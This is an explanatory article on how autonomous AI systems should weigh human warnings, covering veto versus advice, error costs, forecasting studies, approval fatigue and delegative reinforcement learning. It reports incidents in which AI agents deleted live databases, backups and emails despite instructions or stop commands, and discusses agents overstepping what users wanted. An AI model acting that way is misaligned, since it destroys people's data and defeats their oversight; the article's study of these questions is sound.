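# Human advisers to autonomous AI systems: how warnings are used and how far to trust them

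## When the machine decides and people advise

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. People can often still warn it, object, or answer a question, but the system decides what to do with what they say. A person in this role is a human adviser. The idea is nearly as old as the field of AI. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces it to a 1959 paper in which John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told things. Some robotaxis now work this way. According to *Advice, not control* (2026) by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, about 70 people are on duty at any time to advise a fleet of 3,000 cars, and the driving system may use or reject their advice.

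Suppose a company uses an AI agent, here a language model with access to its servers, to deploy software. Partway through an update, the agent plans to delete a database table that its notes list as unused. An engineer watching the log types "Stop, that table is live" into the agent's chat channel. If she is right, the table holds customer orders. If she is wrong, perhaps because she is thinking of a table with a similar name, stopping leaves the update half finished for no reason. The agent has little time to decide and only her message and its own notes to go on.

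This case is invented, but its elements have occurred in real incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit apparently deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to change the software), despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wiped the production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The whole episode took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, so a person would have had to be watching already to type a warning in time.

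### Command, veto, advice, warning

How the agent must respond to the engineer's message depends on how the company built the system, and hardly at all on her grammar. A command names an action that the system must carry out unless it has recognised grounds for refusing. A veto forbids or halts an action, and the system must stay halted even when it calculates that continuing would be better. The system only has to consider advice, and may still do the opposite. A warning is advice that a planned or current action will cause harm, and it can arrive unrequested.

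"Stop, that table is live" looks like both a veto and a factual claim. If the company's system cuts the agent's database access when the engineer types "stop", she has vetoed the deletion. If her message is only added to the text that the model processes before its next step, it is a warning, even if she worded it firmly.

People misjudge whether they have a veto or can only advise. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent connected to her inbox to seek approval before acting, and when it started on her emails she repeatedly commanded it to stop. Her explanation, in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, is that the agent lost the original instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long conversation to fit what the model can process. The entry describes an attempted deletion, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by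 Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. Yue's typed commands were phrased as a veto but had less force than advice, and in the OECD's version she had to intervene physically to stop the agent.

The line between command and advice can also move with the reason for a refusal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine which always does what people ask is possibly unsafe. Their example is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" at a green light while a driver is running the red. They then sort refusals by whether the person may overrule them:

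- Nobody can overrule a refusal when the task is impossible, and nobody should when carrying it out would endanger the surroundings, because bystanders have not agreed to the risk.
- The user may overrule a refusal that protects only the user, or one that rests on law or ethics, provided the user accepts liability.
- Refusals that protect the machine itself, or its schedule, give way in an emergency.

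Under this scheme, an order is binding in one situation and advisory in another. Slavkovik and colleagues list the guide dog among the cases where the owner should have no say, but in their summary, users may overrule refusals made for their own safety. These positions are consistent only if users must know about the risk to overrule a refusal, since the blind owner does not know about the car.

Researchers who build learning systems use "advice" more loosely than this. Najar and Chetouani found definitions covering anything from behavioural constraints to demonstrations, and settled on signals that a teacher can communicate without performing the task, which includes commands. The narrower sense matters more for questions of trust, because how much weight to give advice is only an issue when the system can reject it.

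### The familiar arrangement, reversed

Most studies of advice between people and AI look at the opposite set-up, in which a program suggests and a person decides. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) studied how over 1,100 crowdworkers used such suggestions. They describe two stages, in which a person first heeds or ignores the suggestion and then, if they heed it, decides how far to change their answer. People's beliefs about how well humans and AI perform at the task influenced whether they heeded advice, but those who did used it in much the same way regardless of its source.

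A machine that takes advice from people also has to get through both stages, but it relies on what its designers and training gave it rather than a lifetime's practice at judging other people. When a chatbot gives a person bad advice, the person can notice the error and ignore the advice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent's mistakes have no such buffer, since the effects of deleting a record or completing a payment last after the conversation ends. When the machine decides, the human adviser is no longer the last check before something happens and may struggle to be heard.

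Whether she can do so depends on the design. Waymo's remote staff respond to specific requests from the driving system rather than continuously monitoring the cars. Waymo (2024) compared this to phoning a friend, with the car in control throughout. So the staff can advise but have little opportunity to warn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described the limits of this kind of remote supervision when the vehicles, or the public, need urgent intervention.

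### Two errors with different costs

The agent in the deployment case can go wrong by heeding a bad warning or by ignoring a good one. The costs in this table are made up for illustration.

| | The table is live (the warning is right) | The table is unused (the warning is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | $500: an hour's delay while someone corrects the plan | $500: an hour's delay for nothing |
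| The agent goes on | $200,000: customer orders destroyed | $0: the update finishes on time |

Stopping costs $500 whether or not the engineer is right. Continuing has an expected cost of $200,000 times the chance that the engineer is right. So stopping is cheaper whenever that chance exceeds 0.25% (500/200,000). On these numbers, the agent should stop when almost anyone warns it.

Caution can be expensive. Suppose the update closes a security hole that intruders are already using, and an hour's delay costs $150,000. By the same calculation, stopping is now justified only if the engineer is more than 75 percent likely to be right, even though her warning and the table are unchanged.

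It also matters whether the advice is a warning or an all-clear. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was loading children, its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car was free to reject the answer, but it drove past the bus. There was no crash. Following this false all-clear was dangerous, whereas following a false alarm would have meant only a short wait.

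The evidence does not support blaming the adviser for the whole pattern. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Regulators are also looking at the software. Reuters reported (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times) that on November 9 the US road safety agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the violations came after the company said it had finished installing a fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

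Measuring only how often an agent follows bad advice, or only how often it rejects good advice, makes some agents look better than they are. An agent that ignores everybody, for example, never falls for a bad warning. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of New York in which the advisers are AI agents, therefore scores the rejection of malicious suggestions and the acceptance of useful ones separately. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), which also uses an AI adviser, tests agents with both helpful and malicious advice. Scoring both errors is not yet standard practice. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that ordinary benchmarks, which count completed tasks, reward agents for proceeding even when they lack the information or permission to do so safely. They call this compliance bias. They cite an observation by Kapoor and colleagues that graders for web agents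 give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

### Why no fixed rule works

"Always obey" has an obvious appeal, and Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what it costs. In their model a human gives an order at each step and a robot chooses whether to follow it. (They say "orders", but since the robot may decline, these work as advice.) Both want the same outcome. The human knows what that outcome is worth; the robot has to infer it from the orders. The quantity of interest is the autonomy advantage, the extra reward the robot expects from its own choice over simply doing as it was told:

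Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)]

For a robot that always obeys, Δ is zero by definition. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never has a negative Δ, and that it obeys blindly only if the human is perfectly rational, meaning that every order is the best one available. With any other human, a robot does better if it works out what the person wants and sometimes disobeys. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

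Two assumptions limit where the proof applies. The first is that each round is independent of the last, so a mistake cannot affect later rounds, whereas deleting a table can do lasting harm. The second is that the robot's model of the human is right. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot can find no reason for the order and dismisses it as a mistake. An agent would dismiss the engineer's message in this way if its model left out the possibility that a table might be in use despite its notes. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should make robots err towards obedience.

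The human in these cases means well, but on an open channel, a system that always obeys can be controlled by anyone who can reach it, whether that is the engineer or somebody using her account. Restricting the rule to "always obey a stop" limits the damage but does not eliminate it. In the example of the security hole, an intruder could halt the repair by typing "stop".

A "never obey" rule makes the system ignore the engineer as well as intruders. The system then loses any information only she has, for instance that a colleague moved the orders into the old table that morning without updating the notes.

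### Terms

A system over-relies on advice when it follows advice that the available evidence should have led it to reject, and under-relies when it ignores advice that the evidence should have led it to follow. Both depend on the evidence the system had, not on the result. For example, an agent that checks the table, finds no activity for a year and proceeds despite the warning may still destroy something valuable, but that would be more bad luck than under-reliance.

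The terms *trust* and *reliance* come from research on people who take advice from AI, which treats the two as separate. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The machine counterpart of trust is advisory trust, the weight a system gives an adviser's input based on its information about the adviser's competence, motives and identity. A system can give a warning considerable weight and still continue if the drawbacks of stopping are serious enough.

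A trap is a state in which nothing the system does later can recover the lost value. Deleting a table is a trap if every copy is deleted too, whereas a table with a good backup can be restored, though this may take an afternoon's work. This is why losing the backups at PocketOS was worse than the initial deletion.

Regret is the gap between what the system earned and what a reference policy would have earned. The reference can be the best possible policy or a less demanding one, the adviser's own. With the made-up costs in the first table, an agent that ignores a correct warning loses $200,000 when the best choice would have lost $500, so its regret is $199,500. If it stops for a false alarm, its regret is $500.

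An adviser's hit rate is how often she warns when there is danger, and her false-alarm rate is how often she warns when there is none. Neither rate means much without the other. An engineer who types "stop" at every deployment has a perfect hit rate, but the agent can't tell from her messages which deployments are dangerous.

### The path of a warning

A warning begins when a person notices a danger. The system has to ask for her view or let her speak unprompted, and the channel has to preserve both what she said and who said it. The system then gives the message a weight, which has to change the action while there is still time. In early frameworks for advice-taking programs, as Najar and Chetouani describe them, the program judges the value of advice last, after adding it to its knowledge, but an agent about to delete a table has to judge the advice first.

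## What human warnings add, and what weakens them

Even if the deployment agent is right about unused tables more often than the engineer is, her warning can be worth following, because she may be right when the agent is wrong. The agent then has to recognise those cases, which is harder.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The doctor doesn't need to be good at predicting cinema trips for this fact to override the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare.

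Meehl did not think this gave people a general licence to overrule formulas. In a 1989 paper with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he concluded that clinicians who were free to make exceptions to statistical predictions made too many, and that their wrong corrections outnumbered the right ones.

A little arithmetic shows how demanding the problem is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI, and the same sums work with the roles swapped. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right 90% of the time, while its adviser is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63% of cases. Only the system is right in 27%, and only the adviser in 7%. If the system accepts a share *g* of the adviser's correct objections and a share *b* of her mistaken ones, then:

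accuracy = 0.63 + 0.27 × (1 − b) + 0.07 × g

If the system accepts every objection, its accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, because mistaken objections arise in 27% of cases and correct ones in only 7%. To exceed 90%, it has to accept correct objections at nearly four times the rate of mistaken ones (0.27/0.07). If it accepts 80% of the correct objections and 10% of the mistaken ones, its accuracy rises to 92.9%. An adviser who is less accurate than the system on average can therefore help, but only if something distinguishes her correct objections from her mistaken ones.

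The assumption of independent errors rarely holds, and the errors can be negatively or positively correlated. Someone who knows about the broken leg is likely to be right exactly when the formula fails. An engineer who has read only the same out-of-date notes as the agent will tend to repeat its mistakes, so her agreement is almost no evidence that the agent is right.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a test for whether an expert has information that an algorithm lacks. The test uses groups of cases that the algorithm's inputs don't distinguish. If the expert's judgements still match the outcomes within such a group, the expert must be using other information. In the deployment case, the group might be all the tables that the notes list as unused. If the engineer's past warnings correctly identified which of them were still in use, she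 has a source of information that the system lacks. Alur and colleagues use the same idea to decide where an algorithm should use human feedback in its predictions.

People can also help when they have no information the system lacks, by noticing that it contradicts itself. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with a model and could override it. They were much more likely to improve a decision when they disagreed because the model's rationale looked inconsistent with itself or with the case. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. General suspicion of the model was therefore of little use, and the evaluators needed access to its rationale to do any better.

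### What happened when planners overruled the forecast

Company sales forecasts can show whether people's extra knowledge improves on a computer's prediction, because planners routinely change the computer's figure when they believe they know something it leaves out. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy in three of the four. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and went in the wrong direction more often.

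An earlier working paper on the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives a more detailed breakdown. Three of the companies were manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Software first projected demand from past sales. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to review the projection, with promotion plans, weather forecasts and customer news available. The table shows the share of their changes that went in the right direction. For example, an upward change counts as right if demand exceeded the software's projection. "Large" means larger than the organisation's median change in that direction.

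| Planners' change | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

The retailer's small upward changes did worse than chance. Fildes and colleagues treat the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planners thought their information was, since people make smaller changes when they are unsure. If this is right, the planners had some idea of when their information was reliable, but often made changes when it wasn't.

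Planners could overshoot even when they changed a forecast in the right direction. Downward changes cut the manufacturers' average error from 46.9% to 26.6% of actual sales, and the retailer's from 40.9% to 28.5%. Upward changes raised the manufacturers' average error from 29.1% to 39.6% and doubled the retailer's, from 32.1% to 64.9%. The manufacturers' median error after an upward change fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of far too optimistic forecasts seems to have caused most of the increase in their average error. This doesn't explain the retailer's results, because its median error also doubled.

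An adviser's errors can be mostly in one direction, so a system should keep separate records of her warnings and her all-clears. The planners leaned towards optimism about their own products, whereas an engineer who will take the blame for an outage has reason to lean towards pessimism. This difference may make it wrong to trust warnings more than all-clears simply because a warning, like a downward change, is bad news.

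The figures also support Meehl's worry. Planners were supposed to change forecasts in exceptional circumstances, but the manufacturers changed 63%, 92% and 61% of theirs. The food company that changed 92% was almost certainly changing many in ordinary circumstances. Changing fewer forecasts wasn't enough to prevent bad changes, though. The retailer changed only 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in the other, and its upward changes were the worst of all.

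In laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues review, people changed forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. Lim and O'Connor found in 1995 that people kept doing so while a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. When people had reliable news of a coming event, such as a sales promotion, their changes usually helped.

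### Asking for the missing fact

The planners produced the final forecast themselves. When the machine makes the decision, a person's judgement is one of its inputs, and the designers can choose what to ask for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares asking people for a direct sales forecast with asking them for a "private information adjustment", which is how far the algorithm should move its own forecast to allow for what they know and it doesn't use.

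Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units, and a manager knows of a promotion that should add 30. To give a direct forecast, she has to work out the ordinary level of sales in her head before adding the promotion, and she does this unevenly. On one day she says 120 and on another 140. If she says 120, the algorithm can't tell whether she expects a small promotion or has misjudged ordinary sales. In simplified form:

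direct forecast = ordinary sales + effect of private information + error about ordinary sales + error about private information

private information adjustment = effect of private information + error about private information

A person's direct forecast adds their error in estimating ordinary sales, which the algorithm already estimates well. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that when people make such random errors, asking them only for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions. The advantage grows with the error people make in handling information the algorithm already uses, and shrinks with the error they make about their private information. There is no advantage when the forecaster is perfectly consistent. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

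The same applies to the engineer's message. If she writes "Don't delete it", she combines her reading of the notes, which the agent also has, with whatever else she knows. If she writes "A colleague moved the orders into that table this morning", she gives the agent only the information it lacks. Unlike a bare verdict, this also gives the agent something to check.

An adviser needs to know what information the system already has in order to supply only what is missing. Without that knowledge, people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they have valuable information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. It leads people to rely too much on the algorithm when they know something important and too little when they don't. Three experiments on predicting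 demand showed this pattern, and telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced it, according to a summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal Management Science. An agent could easily attach a list of its inputs to any plan it publishes.

Another approach is to make sure the person has something to add. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a child-protection agency gave its algorithm only a family's case history, while workers also had information about current concerns. The study suggests that this division may have helped workers and algorithm do better together. However, the workers made the final decisions, whereas an autonomous agent makes its own. Withholding facts from such an agent would leave it dependent on somebody speaking up in time.

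Kesavan and colleagues (2025) studied an arrangement closer to the one in which the machine decides. In their field experiment, which the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* also summarises, a US car parts chain let people adjust the forecasts that went into its inventory algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, products from large suppliers, and products with little historical data. The last of these fits the broken-leg account well, since a short sales history gives the algorithm little to work from. High margins, however, raise the value of each correction rather than the chance that it is right.

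Flicker (2025), in the same special issue, separated the person's clue from the decision more fully. A method called FIND corrects a manager's forecast for bias and turns it into a range of possible demand, which determines the order. In eight experiments, some with clues given as images or sounds, FIND's orders did better than both the managers' own and purely algorithmic ones. The managers had noticed something useful but were poor at turning it into an order quantity.

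Adding a person does not always help. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a Swiss technical university, predicted other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. Human monitoring made the students more willing to use automated estimates but made the decisions less accurate. One likely reason is that people working from a short profile have little information that the statistical model lacks.

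### Attention, time and habit

An adviser who knows the relevant fact still has to notice when it matters. Attention tends to fall during a long watch for rare events, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Approving one routine request after another can reduce attention further.

The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs commands. The user's answer is binding, so it is a veto rather than advice, but like advice it depends on the user's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue".

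If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Telling habit from good judgement requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who stops it, which Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

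Some of that decline may arise because testers who click through quickly see more prompts, so they make up a larger share of those who reach the later ones. The testers also had less to lose than most users, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. And Anthropic was testing its own product, and reported the results in a post announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts. Still, these factors would need to have a large effect to explain a catch rate of only 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command.

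The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had let through, so using both would have caught 943, a gain of about half a percentage point. The broken-leg account predicts something like this, because the danger was in the text of the command, where software could find it, and the testers had no outside knowledge of the project. The experiment shows that people are poor at repeating a check that a machine can do. It is much weaker evidence about people who know something the machine doesn't, such as an engineer who knows that a colleague moved the orders this morning.

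Anthropic conceded that the switch might be a step back for people who carefully review every action. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted, an earlier version of the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Here people do have something to add, because they know what they meant by an instruction like "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), while the software has to guess.

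The form of the question also seems to affect how much attention users pay. According to Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed and 3% of its requests to perform single actions. Plans offer more to disagree with, and many of those rejections probably concerned taste rather than danger. But the contrast suggests that users who approve single commands with little thought will engage with a proposal that is large enough to think about. An agent has to take this into account in deciding when to ask for help.

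People who teach learning agents react similarly to constant questions. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a stream of questions left human teachers bored and frustrated. Some reported that they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. The agent still receives answers given in that state, with no obvious sign that they are less useful than the first few.

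Time pressure weakens warnings in another way. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, cites a finding by Snyder and colleagues that people rely on algorithms when they have to decide quickly and when the algorithms outperform people on average. Both conditions will often hold for someone who advises a capable agent. If she has ten seconds and the agent's proposal is on her screen, she may just repeat the agent's opinion, and the agent would then be wrong to count her answer as independent support.

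An adviser may also have too little information, even with plenty of time. Some commands in git, a tool that records versions of code, discard any work the user hasn't saved to the record. Such a command is harmless only if there is no unsaved work. Anthropic now gives its automated check the state of the project before commands of this kind, along with details such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. The software evidently couldn't judge commands from their text alone, and a person who sees only the text has the same problem.

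### Whether people keep warning

The advisers' trust in the agent matters too. An engineer who has warned an agent three times, and each time watched it carry on without replying, has little reason to warn it again. People seem likely to stop giving warnings when nothing happens as a result, though there is little direct evidence about people who advise autonomous AI systems.

In a small experiment by Bignold and colleagues, twenty people with no background in machine learning advised an agent that was learning a simulated task. Ten could only rate its last action as good or bad, while the other ten could recommend its next one. Those who made recommendations gave more accurate advice, gave more of it and were willing to help for longer. They also thought the agent followed their advice better. This fits the idea that people persist when their advice seems to have an effect. But recommending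 an action may also be more interesting than rating one, and with ten people in each group the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Advisers can also be wrong about whether the agent followed their advice. If an agent asks for advice and then succeeds, its adviser may believe the advice was the reason, even if the agent discarded it. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati address this problem in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) by having the agent report how far it followed the advice and which parts it rejected.

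They tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that earns reward for walking. A person looks at pairs of images of the robot and picks the posture they prefer. The winners meet in further pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. Software condenses the results into a "preference tree", with the favourite at the top. The agent then learns from a combined reward for each state *s*:

combined reward(s) = task reward(s) + z(s) × advice reward(s)

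Here the advice reward comes from the person's tree, and *z* is a weight the agent learns. When *z* is close to zero, the advice has little effect. To produce the report, the software reruns the tournament from the same starting pairs, but this time the agent's combined reward picks the winners. If the second tree differs from the first, the agent has departed from the advice.

When the advice suited the task, the two trees matched. The bad advice was to prefer standing upright, which doesn't get a robot to walk, though it sounds reasonable. The agent still learned to walk almost as well as possible, so anyone who looked only at its performance might have concluded that it had taken the advice. Its tree showed that it favoured bent postures instead.

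Verma and colleagues then showed the two trees from the bad-advice case to 20 people. All recognised that the trees expressed different preferences, and 85% (17 people) agreed that the agent's tree favoured bent postures. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The trees did differ, so a participant who would call any two trees different would have answered correctly, and the wording of the second question hinted at the answer by naming the bent posture. The study tested whether people could read the report, not whether they would keep advising after learning that the agent had overruled them.

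Feedback might also make people better advisers. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a system built by Te'eni and colleagues (2025) in which people and a machine-learning model classified messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking, and gave each other feedback. Both improved over eight rounds. A planner who never learns how her changes turned out can't improve this way, although people can also see the results and carry on as before, as they did with Lim and O'Connor's display.

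The timing of the report matters to the engineer as much as its content. If the agent replies "Your warning conflicts with the notes, and I found no activity in that table for a year, so I will delete it in ten minutes", she can tell it about this morning's transfer. After the deletion, the same explanation can only help her next time.

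## Why a learning system needs advice before irreversible actions

An agent that deletes the wrong database table can learn from the mistake only if it gets another chance. Most theory about learning systems assumes that it will get one. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that led to the highest rewards. To be confident that it has found the best action, it has to try the alternatives, including any that do permanent damage.

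### Two environments that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two environments. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every round, while action *b* moves the system to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The second is the same, but with *a* and *b* swapped.

The system can't tell which environment it is in before its first move. If it picks *a* with probability *p*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. So over 1,000 rounds, every algorithm loses about half the available reward or more, on average, in at least one of the environments. The total loss grows with the number of rounds.

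Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call their version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trying an untried action could lead to Hell, but a system that never tries it may miss Heaven.

Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the system can recover from any mistake, or that somebody resets it at intervals. Others score the system only against what it could still achieve from its current position. By that standard, a system in Hell gets a perfect score whatever it does, because every action there is equally good. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees, if they cover a general enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring at random. Suppose a system with two actions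 picks one at random in 1% of rounds. If one action is fatal, the system has a 0.5% chance of taking it by accident in each round, and a 99.3% chance of doing so within 1,000 rounds.

Learning by trial and error may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or on a spacecraft when the simulator leaves out details that matter. The deployment agent could practise on a copy of the database, but a copy made last week would not contain the orders a colleague moved this morning.

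The system has to get the missing information some way other than trial and error. Designers can write some of it down in advance, for example by listing forbidden actions. Kosoy argues that for any task people can already do, somebody has the necessary knowledge, but much of it is complex and partly intuitive, so it may be easier to involve a person while the system learns. In the two-environment example, if the adviser never takes the fatal action, the system can ask her once and tell from her choice which environment it is in.

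### Letting the adviser choose

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, turns this into a general procedure. In each round the system either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the adviser chooses an action, which takes effect as if the system had chosen it, and the system observes her choice and the result. The system cannot overrule her choice, but it decides whether to ask for one, and she cannot give a warning it didn't request.

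The system starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes how the world responds to actions and also how likely the adviser is to choose each action in each state. Kosoy calls an adviser ε-sane (ε is the Greek letter epsilon, here a number between 0 and 1) if two things hold in every state:

- She never chooses an action that reduces the best long-run value the system can still reach. In other words, she never enters a trap.
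- There is an action that is optimal in the long run and that she chooses with probability greater than ε.

A sane adviser can be quite bad at the task. If no action is fatal, someone who picks at random from ten actions is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. A system that always delegated to her would do no better than random guessing, so it has to work out when it can safely stop asking.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

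1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to the system's current belief in it, and keep it for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Find the action that would be best in the current state if that hypothesis were true.
3. Compare this action with all the surviving hypotheses. If the adviser would never take it under one or more of them, delegate. Otherwise, take it.
4. Update the belief in each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, using the result and, after a delegation, the adviser's choice.
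5. Drop any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η (eta).

If step 5 removes the hypothesis that the system drew, the system spends the remaining rounds on actions that the adviser might take under every surviving hypothesis. When there is no such action, it delegates.

Step 3 keeps the system safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. The system then acts alone only when the real adviser might have done the same thing, and she never enters traps.

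### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose a nightly job leaves behind one old table, which the agent can delete, archive or keep. The agent considers three hypotheses, each with an initial probability of one third. The figures are invented.

| Hypothesis | Best action | Fatal actions | Adviser deletes | Adviser archives | Adviser keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk: the tables are unused | Delete | None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
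| Live: they hold current orders | Archive | Delete | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Fragile: they hold current orders, and moving them corrupts the data | Keep | Delete, archive | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The true hypothesis is Live, the threshold η is 5%, and the agent draws a new hypothesis each night. One possible run goes like this:

| Night | Hypothesis drawn | Agent's candidate | What happens | Belief afterwards (Junk / Live / Fragile) |
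|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junk | Delete | The adviser would never delete under Live or Fragile, so the agent delegates. She keeps the table. | 6.7% / 26.7% / 66.7% |
| 2 | Fragile | Keep | The adviser might keep it under all three, so the agent keeps it. | No change |
| 3 | Live | Archive | The adviser would never archive under Fragile, so the agent delegates. She archives the table. | 11.1% / 88.9% / 0% |
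| 4 to 11 | Live | Archive | The adviser might archive under both survivors, so the agent archives. | No change |
| 12 | Junk | Delete | The adviser would never delete under Live, so the agent delegates. She archives the table. | 5.9% / 94.1% / 0% |
| 13 to 29 | Live | Archive | The agent archives. | No change |
| 30 | Junk | Delete | The agent delegates again. The adviser keeps the table. | Junk falls to 1.5% and the agent drops it |

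The three hypotheses start out equally likely, and under them the adviser keeps a table with probability 10%, 40% and 100%. After she keeps one, the first update puts the hypotheses' probabilities in the ratio 10 to 40 to 100, or 6.7%, 26.7% and 66.7%.

The agent delegates to the adviser four times in the first 30 nights, and from night 31 it archives every table without asking. Nobody has told it that deletion is fatal, and it has never deleted a table. It learned the danger from the adviser's choices, because an adviser who knew that the tables were junk would probably have deleted one by then.

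Step 5 introduces some risk, because the system may drop the true hypothesis after an unlikely run of choices. Kosoy shows that the chance is at most η(*N* − 1), which is 10% here. With these figures, such an error could only make the system too cautious, but in general it could be fatal. A lower threshold reduces the risk, but the system then has to delegate more often before it can drop an unlikely hypothesis.

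### How much is lost, and how often the system asks

The system delegates only when it is unsure what the adviser might do, so each of her choices is informative on average. Identifying one of *N* equally likely hypotheses requires ln *N* nats of information, and each delegation supplies at least roughly ηε on average. The expected number of delegations therefore grows no faster than ln *N*/(ηε).

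The full result uses a discount factor, γ (gamma), just below 1. A reward that arrives *n* rounds from now counts for γⁿ of its face value, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 rounds. If the designers choose the threshold and the interval in step 1 to suit γ, then, leaving out constants:

regret ≤ (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

delegations ≤ (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with high probability

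The system's maximum total reward is about 1/(1 − γ), so the bound on the share it loses shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the share lost falls to a tenth, while the bound on delegations rises only tenfold. The loss is measured against the best possible policy, not the adviser's, so the system can end up much better at the task than she is.

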